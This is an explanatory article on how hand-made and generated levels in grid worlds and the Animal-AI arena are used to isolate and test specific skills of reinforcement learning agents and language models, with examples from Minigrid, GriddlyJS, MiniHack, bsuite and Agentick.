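# Level editors and generated training levels for AI agents: how isolated levels show what an agent can and cannot do

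## Agents, levels and level generators

A level is one configuration of a game or simulated world, such as a maze layout or a room with its doors and hazards in fixed places. Developers train AI agents on levels and also use levels to test which skills an agent has and which it lacks. Some levels are made by a person who places the walls and objects by hand, and others by a program that can produce thousands of them. A large part of designing levels well is making ones that require only one skill, because when an agent fails a level that requires five, it is hard to tell which skill the agent lacks.

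### How an agent learns from a level

An agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. The environment includes the rules of that world, the possible actions and the reward, a numerical score the agent receives after each action. *Basic Usage*, the Farama Foundation's introduction to the Gymnasium software library, describes the exchange as a loop. The agent gets an observation, such as a game screen, and picks an action, such as a button press. The environment then changes and returns a new observation and a reward. The loop repeats until the episode ends because the agent has finished the task, failed at it or run out of time. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its next action. The policy is now usually a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each action.

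Minigrid is a free library of small two-dimensional worlds. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes each world as a grid of square tiles, which are either empty or occupied by an object such as a wall, a key or a goal. The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens a door) and done. In many tasks it sees only seven by seven tiles, so most of a large grid is out of sight. *GriddlyJS* (Bamford, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) argues that such simple worlds drastically reduce the resources needed for training and still pose the field's main problems, including exploration and planning. It acknowledges that a grid cannot directly represent a robot's continuous motion.

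Reinforcement learning methods improve a policy by trial and error, without telling the agent which action was right. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), in most of these algorithms the agent repeatedly observes the state, acts, and then observes the next state and the reward. Many algorithms use that record to adjust the policy so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. They try to increase the return, which is the sum of future rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the quicker route has a slightly higher return.

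A reinforcement learning agent cannot learn from a reward it never receives. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes a grid task, Deep Sea, in which the agent collects the main reward only if it moves right at all N steps. A random policy does this with probability 2⁻ᴺ, or about once in a million episodes when N = 20. By default, Minigrid similarly gives no reward until the agent completes the whole mission.

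The same description fits agents that run on large language models. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, treat the model's internal parameters as the policy. The actions are text, including calls to outside tools. The observations include web pages and program output, and the reward may come from checking whether the answer is correct. A level for such an agent might be one broken program to repair.

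### A key, a door and a strip of lava

In *Door Key*, a task in the Farama Foundation's Minigrid, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green goal square. In *Lava Gap*, another Minigrid task, it must pass through a narrow gap in a vertical strip of lava, and touching the lava ends the episode with a reward of zero.

The two can be combined on a grid of nine by nine tiles with a wall around the edge. An inner wall with a locked door separates a small room on the left from a larger one on the right. The agent and the key start in the left room. A strip of lava with a single gap runs from top to bottom of the right room, and the goal is in the far corner. The rules (a key opens a locked door, lava ends the episode) belong to the environment. The exact positions of the key, the door and the gap make up the level. Moving the gap down by one tile creates a different level of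 the same environment.

Minigrid scores both tasks with the same formula. A success earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), and a failure earns 0. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) allows 500 steps for a 16-by-16 Door Key grid. Under that limit, an agent that finishes in 50 steps earns 0.91 and one that needs 250 earns 0.55.

An agent can earn 0 for several reasons. It may never have found the key, or it may have stood in front of the key without picking it up, or carried it without trying it on the door. It may have opened the door and then walked into the lava, either because its policy responds to lava as it does to floor or because it turned one tile too early at the gap. It may be able to do every step but have wandered until time ran out. On a bigger grid, it may have seen the door, gone to get the key and then forgotten the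 way back. In the Farama Foundation's *Crossing*, a related family of Minigrid tasks, falling into lava and running out of time also both earn 0.

A recording of the episode helps narrow down the cause of a failure, because it shows whether the agent ended in the lava or ran out of time. But if the agent never gets through the door, the recording doesn't show how it handles lava, and the developer may fix the first fault only to find a second.

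Averaging over a whole game makes this worse. If half of a game's 100 levels contain lava, an agent that passes every level without lava and none with it scores 50%. An agent that passes half of each kind gets the same score but needs quite different repairs. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) ran a competition with 300 tests in ten categories of skill. At the halfway point, the leading entries scored around 40% overall, but they did better at navigation and at choosing between rewards than at keeping track of objects that had gone out of sight. Beyret and colleagues consider such a profile more informative than a single overall score, and it seems more useful for deciding what to fix next.

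### Isolated and combined levels

The nine-by-nine level is a combined level, which an agent can pass only by using several skills together. In an isolated level, passing depends mainly on one skill. A developer can make isolated levels from this example by changing it. For the key, the developer can end the episode with a success as soon as the agent picks it up. For the door, the agent can start right in front of it, holding the key. For the lava, the developer can remove the inner wall, which leaves a level close to Lava Gap.

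An isolated level tests mainly one skill but can require others. Even Lava Gap requires the agent to steer, and Door Key combines fetching a key with unlocking a door. How finely to divide skills between levels is a matter of judgment.

Existing collections contain families of this sort. MiniHack, a set of environments based on the rules of the dungeon game NetHack, has a task with several connected rooms. One version adds monsters, another adds locked doors, a third replaces the walls with lava, and an "Extreme" version combines all three changes. In MiniHack's *Lava Crossing*, the agent can cross a river of lava by levitating. In the simplest versions it starts with the necessary potion or ring, and in harder ones it must first pick the object up. In Minigrid's Crossing tasks, the developer can replace the lava with ordinary walls, so that the agent still has to find the opening but a wrong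 step no longer ends the episode.

Comparative psychologists used tests like these long before anyone trained a neural network. According to Beyret and colleagues, the experimenter assumes only basic functions that the animal is known to have, such as moving and wanting food. Success must require the skill being studied, so the experimenter must remove or control for every other way to succeed. In a radial maze, for example, corridors containing food run outward from a centre. A rat that keeps returning to corridors it has already explored is not showing spatial memory, but odours can confound the result because a rat may appear to have a good memory when it is following the smell of the food.

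Game designers do something similar to teach players. In the opening rooms of Valve's *Portal* (2007), the player walks through ready-made portals before getting the device that creates them. Only later rooms combine portals with hazards.

In software, a unit test runs one small piece of a program on its own, so that a failure shows where the fault is. Osband and colleagues use the same term for their suite. In one of their tests, the agent sees a signal, either −1 or +1, at the first step and must reproduce it at the last. An agent with a recurrent network (one that carries information forward from step to step) performed well up to a length of 30 steps and essentially at random beyond that. The cause was easy to find because the agent's training procedure passed corrections back through only 30 steps. In a large game, the same limit might have lowered the score slightly, with no sign of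 the cause.

### Generators, seeds and level distributions

A person can draw the nine-by-nine level tile by tile in an editor, or a program called a level generator can place the tiles. The sample generator that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues print has four instructions: make an empty grid, put walls around it, put the goal in a corner, and place the agent at random. According to *Rank the Episodes* (2021), most Minigrid environments generate a new grid this way for every episode.

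A generator for the key, door and lava level is only a little more complicated. The grid has seven rows and seven columns inside its outer wall. If the inner wall always fills the third column, the lava fills the fifth, and the goal stays in its corner, the door can be in any of 7 rows and the key on any of the 14 tiles in the left room. The agent can start on any of the 13 remaining tiles in that room, facing any of 4 directions, and the gap in the lava can be in any of 7 rows. This gives 7 × 14 × 13 × 4 × 7 = 35,672 different levels.

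This range, together with the probability of each level in it, is the level distribution. The probabilities matter as much as the range. A generator that puts the door in the middle row nine times out of ten can still produce all 35,672 levels, but an agent that trains on it will rarely see a door near a corner. Difficulty can also be a property of the distribution. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels and two difficulty settings, easy and hard. The settings describe the distribution as a whole, and individual levels vary widely in difficulty under both.

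Not every generated level has a solution. If the generator above could also put the lava in the fourth column, directly behind the inner wall, an agent stepping through the door would land in lava unless the gap was in the same row as the door, which is one case in seven. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of Procgen levels are solvable but do not guarantee it. An agent may therefore fail a level because it is unsolvable.

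A generator makes its random choices with a calculation that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed produces the same level, so researchers can recreate a level on which an agent failed or state exactly which levels it trained on. However, levels with neighbouring seeds, such as 42 and 43, need be no more alike than any other two. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) contrasts Procgen, which accepts only a seed, with Minigrid, where a researcher can also specify the location, starting state and appearance of a level's objects. With seeds alone, a developer who wants a level with a door and no lava has to keep generating levels until one fits. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that environments which rely entirely on random generation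 limit how precise an experiment can be. They recommend generators that let researchers control some of the features.

### Training levels and test levels

During training, the algorithm updates the policy based on what happens on the level, while during a test the policy stays fixed and the developer only records the score. Any level can be used for either, but a level already used for training makes a poor test.

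Suppose an agent trains for a million episodes on a single copy of the nine-by-nine level. Minigrid worlds are deterministic by default, so the same sequence of actions earns the reward every time. The agent can learn that sequence without learning to recognize a key or tell lava from floor. If it later passes that level, the score doesn't show whether it has those skills or memorized a route. Cobbe and colleagues raise the same doubt about the older Atari benchmarks, where agents repeatedly meet nearly identical situations.

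Separate training and test data have long been standard elsewhere in machine learning. Kirk and colleagues point out that much reinforcement learning research instead tested policies on the same environment they were trained on, and that these policies often failed after slight changes. Procgen's standard procedure trains agents on a fixed set of levels, 200 at the easy setting or 500 at the hard one, and tests them on the full distribution. Levels kept out of training are called held-out levels. The Farama Foundation's *Dist Shift* separates training from testing with only two slightly different lava layouts, one for each.

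It is harder to decide how different the held-out levels should be. Beyret and colleagues trained an agent on randomly varied mazes of one type, two cells by two, and it solved 99% of such mazes in testing but 41% of circular mazes. Testing on new seeds therefore guards against memorized layouts but doesn't show whether the agent can find its way through mazes in general. Animal psychologists would consider practice on similar mazes a flaw in the experiment.

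A developer who trains an agent on a test level can no longer use that level to test the agent. Beyret and colleagues kept all 300 of their tests secret until the competition ended, so that no entrant could train on them. They wrote that once the tests were public, it would be even more important for anyone using them to disclose how the agent had been trained.

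## Making levels by hand in a level editor

A generator can produce thousands of versions of the key, door and lava level, but somebody must first decide that such a level is worth having. Developers often try out such ideas in a level editor, where they place the objects, play the level themselves and then watch a trained agent attempt it. GriddlyJS, the editor that Bamford and colleagues built, covers all of these steps and runs in a web browser, but it handles only grid worlds.

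### Writing the rules and placing the objects

The rules come first. In GriddlyJS they sit in a text file with three parts. One lists the objects, another lists the actions and their effects, and the third describes the environment as a whole, including when an episode ends. Bamford and colleagues illustrate the format with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a character pushes boxes into holes. The rules are short enough to give in full:

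- The character can move onto an empty tile or a hole.
- A box can move onto an empty tile.
- When the character moves against a box, the box moves the same way.
- When a box moves onto a hole, the box disappears and the agent earns a reward of 1.
- The agent wins when no boxes are left.

No rule forbids walking through walls. The character stops at a wall because the file contains no rule for moving onto one.

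The levels are text too, with one character per tile. The row "w..hA.w" represents a wall, two empty tiles, a hole, the agent, another empty tile and a wall. Few people would want to type a large level this way, so GriddlyJS has a visual editor that writes the text as the developer picks objects from a menu and paints them onto the grid. A training program outside the browser can then load the text and set up the same level.

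Changes to the rules take effect at once, so a developer who wants lava to reduce the reward instead of ending the episode can edit the rule and then walk into the lava to check. Bamford and colleagues note that in other systems, a new reward rule can require recompiling the environment and writing test cases for it.

### Playing the level first

Playing a level for a few minutes will catch crude mistakes, such as a key that lies behind the door it opens. GriddlyJS automatically assigns keyboard keys to the actions and can show the game's internal variables while the developer plays.

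The editor can also record the session. A recording contains the list of actions and either the level's text or the seed that recreates the level, so anyone can replay it. A recording that ends at the goal shows that the level has a solution, which most generators can't guarantee. The developer can replay this solution after editing the level and, if it no longer works, should check whether the level still has one.

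An agent may find a shortcut that the designer missed, so the recording doesn't show that the designer's solution is the only one. The level may also be unreasonable for an agent that sees less than the person did. In a later paper on the Animal-AI Environment, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues describe three camera views for human players: the agent's own view, a view from behind it and a view from overhead. The agent gets only the first, so designers can judge the difficulty more fairly by playing in that view.

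It also helps to test a level with an agent that acts at random. MiniHack includes a script for this, and Voudouris and colleagues supply random agents for estimating the score expected by chance. If a random agent sometimes passes a level, an occasional pass by a trained agent is weak evidence of skill.

### Watching a policy and changing one thing

After converting a trained policy to a suitable format, the developer can load it into GriddlyJS, which runs it in the browser on whichever level is open. Training happens elsewhere, but the developer can test the same policy on a slightly different level without retraining it.

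Suppose an agent opens the door in the nine-by-nine level and then walks into the lava. The door is in the second row and the gap in the sixth. The developer moves the gap to the second row, directly opposite the door, and runs the policy again. If the agent now gets through, the failure had something to do with the detour along the edge of the lava. But an agent that ignored lava and walked straight ahead would also get through. A sensible next edit is to move the gap down one row, so that walking straight ahead ends in the lava.

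Each edit changes one thing. If the developer had moved the gap and also removed the lock from the door, they could not tell from a pass which change had helped. It also helps to run the policy several times before and after an edit, because GriddlyJS draws each action at random from the policy's probabilities, so the same policy can pass a level on one run and fail it on the next. One failure before the edit and one pass after it may be luck, but a rise from two passes in ten to nine in ten is evidence that the edit made a difference.

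Bamford and colleagues point out that a developer can edit a level during an episode, for instance by blocking a corridor the agent is about to enter, to see whether the policy adapts.

### Editors for other worlds

MiniHack takes its rules from NetHack, so a designer cannot redefine what lava does but can use NetHack's existing monsters and items. There are more than 500 monsters and 450 items, according to Meta AI's *MiniHack a new sandbox for open ended reinforcement learning*. The designer lays out a level by drag and drop in MiniHack's browser-based *Level Editor*, then copies out a description file to use in a training program.

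MiniHack's *Description files* describes two types of file. In a maze file, the designer draws a fixed layout in characters. In a room file, the designer lists some rooms and NetHack places them. In both types, the designer can specify most details exactly or leave them to chance, for example by asking for a lichen on a particular tile, any fungus on that tile, or any monster anywhere. The designer can therefore start with a single hand-made level and turn the file into a small level generator by changing one line at a time.

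Level files can also include random choices. In an example from the tutorial, MiniHack's *des-file format*, the program rolls two six-sided dice and fills the right-hand side of the map with ice if the total is below 7 and with lava otherwise. Ice results from 15 of the 36 possible rolls and lava from the other 21. The tutorial shows twelve sample levels from this file. Designers should probably also draw several samples, since a single picture shows only one of the possible results.

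Like other generators, MiniHack's level files can produce unsolvable levels. If the designer leaves out the command that adds corridors, the rooms are not connected. To avoid a similar problem, one of MiniHack's own examples turns a third of an open map into clouds and a quarter of the remaining floor into trees, then clears two winding paths between opposite corners so that every corner stays reachable.

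The Animal-AI Environment is a three-dimensional arena whose levels are text files that give each object's position, size and colour. It is easy to make objects overlap by mistake in such a file. When this happens, the environment keeps the object listed first and puts the other somewhere else without stopping with an error, so the mistake is hard to notice. Voudouris and colleagues show a ramp that appeared in the wrong part of the arena because its intended place overlapped with another object. If the agent needed that ramp to reach the food, the level would have become impossible. Their graphical configuration assistant puts a red border around overlapping objects. It also starts faster than the environment, so designers can make many small changes without waiting.

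A companion tool generates variants of a single Animal-AI level. The designer can ask for random colours, give a list of permitted values, or make one value depend on another. Voudouris and colleagues suggest using the variants to check whether an agent is sensitive to things that shouldn't matter. If an agent finds the food behind a blue wall but fails when the wall is green, its first success was poor evidence that it could navigate around walls.

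Researchers have kept building editors like these. Kinetix's *Investigating large-scale training of RL agents in a vast and diverse space* presents 74 hand-designed levels in a simulated two-dimensional physics world. It also provides a public editor, from which researchers can export levels for training or testing. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination, comes with an editor for Minigrid-style levels that runs in a browser or, for people working on a remote machine, in a text terminal. The editor prevents invalid placements and fills in details such as the agent's starting position and how far the agent can see. A separate recorder saves what an agent did so that people can mark where it went wrong.

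### Editing by typed request

Some tools from 2026 let the designer describe a change in words. With *SR-Platform* (2026), which builds simulated scenes for robots, a user can type "remove the chair next to the conveyor" and the software finds the chair and deletes it. *EnvDreamer* (2026) uses a language model to turn the user's request into commands to a running world in Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine. It then returns pictures and a compact description of the scene for the user to check. In *PlayTrain* (2026), a language model writes a whole game in JavaScript, and a fast training system then trains agents on it in minutes. This shortens training, which is usually the slowest part of the cycle.

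These tools save the most effort in large, detailed scenes, where placing every object by hand would take hours. They are less obviously useful for isolated levels. *World Craft* (2026), which builds small towns from text, describes human language as highly ambiguous and turning a vague description into a precise layout as extremely challenging. A chair placed slightly too far left rarely matters in a furnished room, but in the lava level one tile determines whether the agent can walk straight ahead. A designer could type exact coordinates, but clicking on the tile is probably quicker.

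### One hundred escape rooms

Bamford and colleagues also tested how an agent trained on generated levels performs on hand-made ones. They modified Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, by removing hunger, enemies and weapons. In the resulting escape rooms, the agent has to reach a cherry tree, which earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The agent also earns 1 the first time it completes each intermediate achievement, such as making a pickaxe.

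The 100 handmade levels took roughly eight hours to make, just under five minutes each, and each has a recorded human solution. The first is an ordinary maze. In level 30, the agent must collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe at a work table and use it to clear stones from its path. It then has to cross water by repeatedly putting a stone down and picking it up again, which leaves walkable ground behind. In level 37, the agent must also make a stone pickaxe and then an iron one, because a diamond blocks the way to the tree and only the iron pickaxe can remove it. Level 100 uses the rule that moving towards water is safe but turning towards lava ends the episode. The agent has to prepare the ground along its route before it can face the lava safely.

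The agent trained only on levels from a modified version of Crafter's own generator, which added one cherry tree to each. Bamford and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for 50 million steps, and repeated the training with ten seeds. At regular intervals they tested the policy on all 100 hand-made levels and on 100 generated ones, with a limit of 500 steps per episode. Throughout training, the agent solved the generated levels at a significantly higher rate than the hand-made ones. They describe its performance on the hand-made levels as poor.

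Bamford and colleagues conclude that random generation has difficulty producing the structures from which an agent could learn to handle human designs. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the agent could reach the tree in most of the generated levels by walking over land and only occasionally had to cut down trees or build a bridge. It could therefore do well on them with few skills beyond walking, while many of the hand-made levels required a sequence of tools. A generator that blocked the path more often might have produced a better agent, and they did not train one on hand-made levels for comparison. Still, the hand-made levels, which took about one working day to build in an editor, showed that the agent was much less capable than its score on generated levels suggested.

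### Why random placement rarely makes a puzzle

A puzzle depends on many tiles being right at once. In the nine-by-nine level, the inner wall needs six wall tiles besides the door, and the lava strip needs six lava tiles besides the gap. Suppose a generator chose floor, wall or lava for each tile with equal probability. Even with the door and the gap in place, all twelve tiles would be right in only about one in 531,000 (3¹²) levels. If one of the six wall tiles came out as floor, the agent could walk around the door and would never need the key.

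Real generators do better than this because programmers build some structure into them. The generator described earlier always makes a complete wall because it has an instruction to make one. Crafter's generator uses a noise function that gives neighbouring tiles similar terrain, so it produces lakes and forests instead of scattered single tiles, and occasionally the cherry tree ends up on an island. But smooth terrain doesn't make it likely that the coal will lie just beyond the reach of a wooden pickaxe, or that the only diamond will block the only path. A programmer could write rules for such an arrangement, but would first have to think of the puzzle, which is easier to do in a level editor.

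### What hand-made levels cost

Drawing all 35,672 versions of the key, door and lava level would take about 2,850 hours at the escape-room designers' speed, more than a year of full-time work. Since a generator would avoid that effort, designers' time is better used on tests, or on a few unusual training levels, than on a whole training set.

Designers also test only for the difficulties that occur to them. Someone who has just watched an agent walk into lava will probably draw more lava, and a hundred levels by one team are likely to reflect that team's habits. Bamford and colleagues raise a broader concern about their own tool, GriddlyJS. If many researchers build on it, its biases could spread through the field. The most obvious bias is that every world is a grid, so they recommend experiments that compare agents trained in grid worlds with agents trained in continuous ones.

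More designers would help with the narrower problem. A researcher can publish a GriddlyJS environment on a web page with a trained policy, and Bamford and colleagues hope outsiders will draw levels on which the policy fails. When it was released, though, GriddlyJS did not store users' levels on a server, so researchers would have had to collect them some other way.

Bamford and colleagues also propose training on the hardest of these levels. A developer would train a policy on random levels, test it on a batch of hand-made ones, add the ones it did worst on to the training set and repeat with a new batch. They expect this to make policies considerably more robust, by analogy with work on question-answering systems, but they did not try it. Designers would also have to make new levels for every round, since those added to training could no longer serve as tests.

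The Animal-AI tests are no longer secret. After the competition, Voudouris and colleagues trained two agents on one variant of each of the 300 tasks and then tested them on all three variants, so the agents had practised on a third of the test levels. Their scores would have placed them 25th and 61st out of 64 in the original competition. These placings overstate how well the agents did compared with the original entries, whose developers had not seen the tests.

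## Designing a level that tests one skill

A level tests a skill well if agents that have the skill pass and agents that lack it fail. An agent without the skill may pass by using a shortcut, and an agent with the skill may fail because of something else in the level, such as awkward controls. Keeping the level simple reduces both risks. The designer usually also needs a control level that does not require the skill but is otherwise the same.

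### Removing everything except the lava

To test whether an agent avoids lava, a developer can remove the key, the door and the inner wall from the nine-by-nine level, leaving a strip of lava with one gap. If the agent starts against the left-hand wall, in the middle row and facing the lava, its seven-by-seven view covers the whole room, so it has nothing to remember. A generous step limit gives slow agents time to finish.

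In the control level, wall tiles replace the lava, as they can in Minigrid's Crossing tasks. If the agent fails both levels, it has trouble finding its way, and its failure on the lava level doesn't show how it handles lava. If it passes the level with walls but fails the one with lava, the lava caused the failure.

Even then, the agent may recognize lava but steer badly, since it can recover from a wrong turn at a wall but not at lava. Another version, with lava and a gap three tiles wide, helps to distinguish bad steering from a failure to recognize lava, provided the gap stays out of the agent's straight path. The wider gap should help a lot if the agent steers badly, but only a little if it treats lava as floor.

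### The ten categories of the Animal-AI Testbed

The Animal-AI Testbed applies this approach to a range of skills. It consists of the competition tests described earlier, which the organizers later released as 900 configurations. These are divided into ten categories, which the Testbed calls "levels". Each category has 30 tasks, and each task has three variants that differ in details such as the agent's starting position or the size of the food. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues describe a fenced arena, 40 times as wide as the agent, in which the agent collects balls that stand for food and avoids red zones that end the episode.

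| Category | What the tasks contain |
|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Food in an open arena |
| 2. Preferences | A choice between rewards, for example in a Y-shaped maze |
| 3. Static obstacles | Food wholly or partly behind other objects |
| 4. Avoidance | Food placed around harmful zones |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Food whose place the agent must infer, or food resting out of reach on other objects |
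| 6. Generalization | Tasks from categories 1–5 with changed features, such as differently coloured walls |
| 7. Internal modelling | Tasks from categories 1–5 in which the lights go out |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Food that goes out of sight |
| 9. Numerosity and advanced preferences | A choice between different sizes and numbers of food items |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Food the agent can get only by moving something else |

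The early categories are a check on the later ones. An agent that doesn't go to food in an empty arena will also fail to find it behind a wall, regardless of what it has learned about hidden objects. Beyret and colleagues note that an AI system, unlike an animal, may not be able to push an object, so they supplied a practice arena where agents could learn such skills without seeing the test layouts. Categories 6 and 7 reuse earlier kinds of task with a different appearance or lighting, so the earlier tasks can serve as controls.

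Fifty-nine children aged 6 to 10 played four tasks from each category and did significantly better overall than the best competition entries. The two leading entries beat the children at food retrieval and roughly matched them on preferences. Object permanence, numerosity and causal reasoning were hard for both the children and the AI entries.

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues compared their two trained agents with two simple programs. One acted at random and would have placed 60th of 64 in the competition, one place above their trained PPO agent. The other learned nothing and followed a few fixed rules, such as heading for any food it saw and changing direction when stuck. It would have placed 27th, just behind Dreamer-v3, the better of the two trained agents. An agent can evidently reach the upper half of the table by walking towards visible food, so a respectable overall rank is not evidence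 that it has the skills tested in the later categories.

Language models also did worse than the children, at least in 2024. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the children's 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three times each. The models passed some tasks in the first two categories and a few in later ones, but never did better than the ten best competition entries. All three models are now long out of date, and the way they had to move around the arena explains some of their failures, as described below.

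### Food that disappears

Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested it with three tasks in the Animal-AI arena, each with matching control levels:

- **Cups.** The agent watches food drop into one of three walled enclosures, then climbs a ramp into one of them. It can't climb out again, so a wrong choice is final. In the control levels the walls are transparent or missing.
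- **Holes.** From the top of a large ramp, the agent watches food fall into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes. In the control levels the holes are so shallow that the food stays in view.
- **Rolling food.** The agent can't move while the food rolls from the middle of the arena to one side. It ends up behind a wall or, in the control levels, in plain sight.

The agents played more than 4,000 levels, and thirty children aged 4 to 7 played a small selection of them. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues trained five versions each of PPO and Dreamer-v3 on different mixtures of levels. The table shows the percentage of levels passed by three of these ten agents, the random agents, a rule-following agent and the children.

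| | Cups, visible | Cups, hidden | Holes, visible | Holes, hidden | Rolling, visible | Rolling, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Rule-following agent | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| PPO, trained on basic tasks | 5 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Dreamer-v3, trained on basic tasks | 4 | 2 | 44 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| Dreamer-v3, trained on basic and control tasks | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
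| Children | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |

The clearest result comes from the levels with holes. The second Dreamer-v3 agent passed 70% of them when the food was visible, about as many as the children, so it could get down the ramp and into the right hole. When the food was out of sight, it passed 6%. Some of that drop may come from unfamiliarity, because the agent had trained on the visible levels but not the hidden ones. However, the Dreamer-v3 agent that trained only on basic tasks had practised neither kind, and it still fell from 44% to 4%. The rule-following agent, which has no memory by design, fell from 58% to 4%.

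The cup levels are much less informative about these learning agents, because the agents passed hardly any of the levels with visible food. Their failures with hidden food could come from trouble with the ramps. Without the control levels, a developer would have seen scores near zero on both the cups and the holes and might have drawn the same conclusion from each.

Controls work best when they share the layout of the test. A separate check of basic movement would not have been enough. The second Dreamer-v3 agent passed only 18% of the basic tasks it was first trained on, compared with 34% for the random agents, but it did better than the other learning agents at the visible holes.

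The right chance baseline also depends on the task. Random agents passed 7% of the hidden cup levels, probably mostly because they rarely got up a ramp. An agent with no object permanence that always climbed a randomly chosen ramp would pass about a third, more than either the random agents or the rule-following agent. The children passed 61%, well above a third, so they were not just guessing.

With rolling food, the rule-following agent passed 49% of the hidden levels, presumably because there are few places to look and it keeps walking around walls until it sees food. Dreamer-v3 passed 21%, far more than the random agents' 3%, but this is weak evidence of object permanence because the rule-following agent has no memory and did more than twice as well. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues say an agent should beat both baselines, and conclude that only the children showed robust object permanence.

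### Shortcuts and changes of colour

An agent could pass hidden cup and hole levels without representing the food as still existing, by going to where it last saw the food and searching from there. Some levels of the rolling task block this shortcut by switching off the lights while the food is in the middle, equally far from both sides. When the lights come back on, the food is out of sight, and the agent has to work out where it went from the direction the food was moving or from the positions of the walls.

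When the food rolls, an agent can use a different shortcut and go behind the largest wall. That fails with the cups, whose walls are equally wide, and with the holes, where there are no walls. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues chose the tasks partly for this reason. An agent that did well on all three would have to use something better than either shortcut, or have learned both and when to use each. Researchers can also study the problem with agents whose skills they know in advance. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) tests a statistical method for inferring skills from scores, partly on artificial "fraudster" agents that only seem to have object permanence.

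Level variants like those described earlier can show whether an agent relies on an irrelevant feature. Suppose the key in a Door Key level is always yellow and nothing else in the room is. An agent that collects the key may have learned to fetch keys or to fetch yellow things. To find out which, the designer can make the key and the door blue and add a yellow ball. If the agent now goes to the ball, it was following the colour. Agents can also rely on position. In the game CoinRun, agents that had always found the coin at the far end of a level ran past it when researchers moved it.

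An agent may fail after a change of colour because it never saw the new colour in training, not because it learned a shortcut. It is therefore better to use colours that the agent has seen on other objects. The designer also has to be sure that the changed feature is irrelevant to the task. In Minigrid, a key opens only a door of its own colour, so both have to change together. In Animal-AI, wall colours are arbitrary, but a green ball is food and a red one is harmful.

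An agent that passes every colour variant has shown only that it doesn't depend on colour. It may still depend on position, size or the order in which things appear, and the designer has to think of each possibility and test it separately.

### BabyAI, bsuite and Agentick

BabyAI, a set of levels built on Minigrid and released in 2019, gives the agent a short instruction such as "go to the red ball". Its designers list the competencies each level requires, such as ignoring distracting objects, finding the way through several rooms, unlocking doors and understanding descriptions of location. Some levels differ by little more than one competency. For example, one level places a red ball among grey distractors, and the next adds distractors in other colours, so the agent has to tell the ball from objects such as a red box.

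Researchers still use these levels. *PriorZero* (2026) trained two agents across 18 of them. One used a learned model of the world, and the other also took suggestions from a language model. On SynthLoc, where many instructions describe an object by its location, the first agent learned nothing useful and the second reached a return of 0.96. SynthLoc also requires several other skills, so this gap doesn't show which skills the language model supplied.

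Each experiment in Osband and colleagues' suite, bsuite, instead raises a single difficulty gradually. In the memory test described earlier, that difficulty is the delay between the signal and the answer. Reading the signal and giving the answer are no harder with a delay of 40 steps than with a delay of 5, so the short versions serve as controls for the long ones. Varying the delay also measures how much memory the agent has, which a single pass or fail would not.

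The odds of succeeding by chance change along such a scale. In Deep Sea, the exploration task described earlier, a random policy reaches the main reward about once in a thousand episodes at N = 10, and far less often at N = 20. An agent could therefore succeed at N = 10 by luck during a long training run, but it needs deliberate exploration to succeed regularly at N = 20.

bsuite keeps perception trivial so that the measurement is precise. In Animal-AI the agent usually has to work from images and steer a body with momentum. Beyret and colleagues chose this deliberately, since animals also depend on perception and movement, but it gives every test more ways to go wrong.

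In Agentick, a more recent benchmark, agents trained from scratch and language models play the same levels. Berseth (2026), in *Agentick*, presents 37 generated grid-world tasks in six categories: navigation, planning, reasoning, memory, generalization and multi-agent coordination. Scores build in the random baseline:

score = (agent's return − random agent's return) ÷ (reference program's return − random agent's return)

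A random agent scores 0, and a program written specially for the task scores 1. If the random agent earns a reward of 0.2 on some task and the program earns 1.0, an agent that earns 0.6 is halfway between them and scores 0.5.

The best overall score, 0.447, came from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open language model that Berseth had trained on 250,000 moves made by the reference programs. GPT-5 mini scored 0.309 with no training on the tasks, and PPO scored 0.287 with a separate policy for every task and difficulty setting. The fine-tuned Qwen model led in four categories, GPT-5 mini led in generalization, and PPO led in multi-agent coordination.

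At the hard setting, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved nearly every level of a task about discovering which tools work together. All three failed every level of five reasoning tasks, including a puzzle in which switching one light also switches others. These results are not enough evidence for Berseth's suggestion that prompting alone cannot produce the systematic search these puzzles need, because Berseth tested only cheaper versions from each model family and no flagship model.

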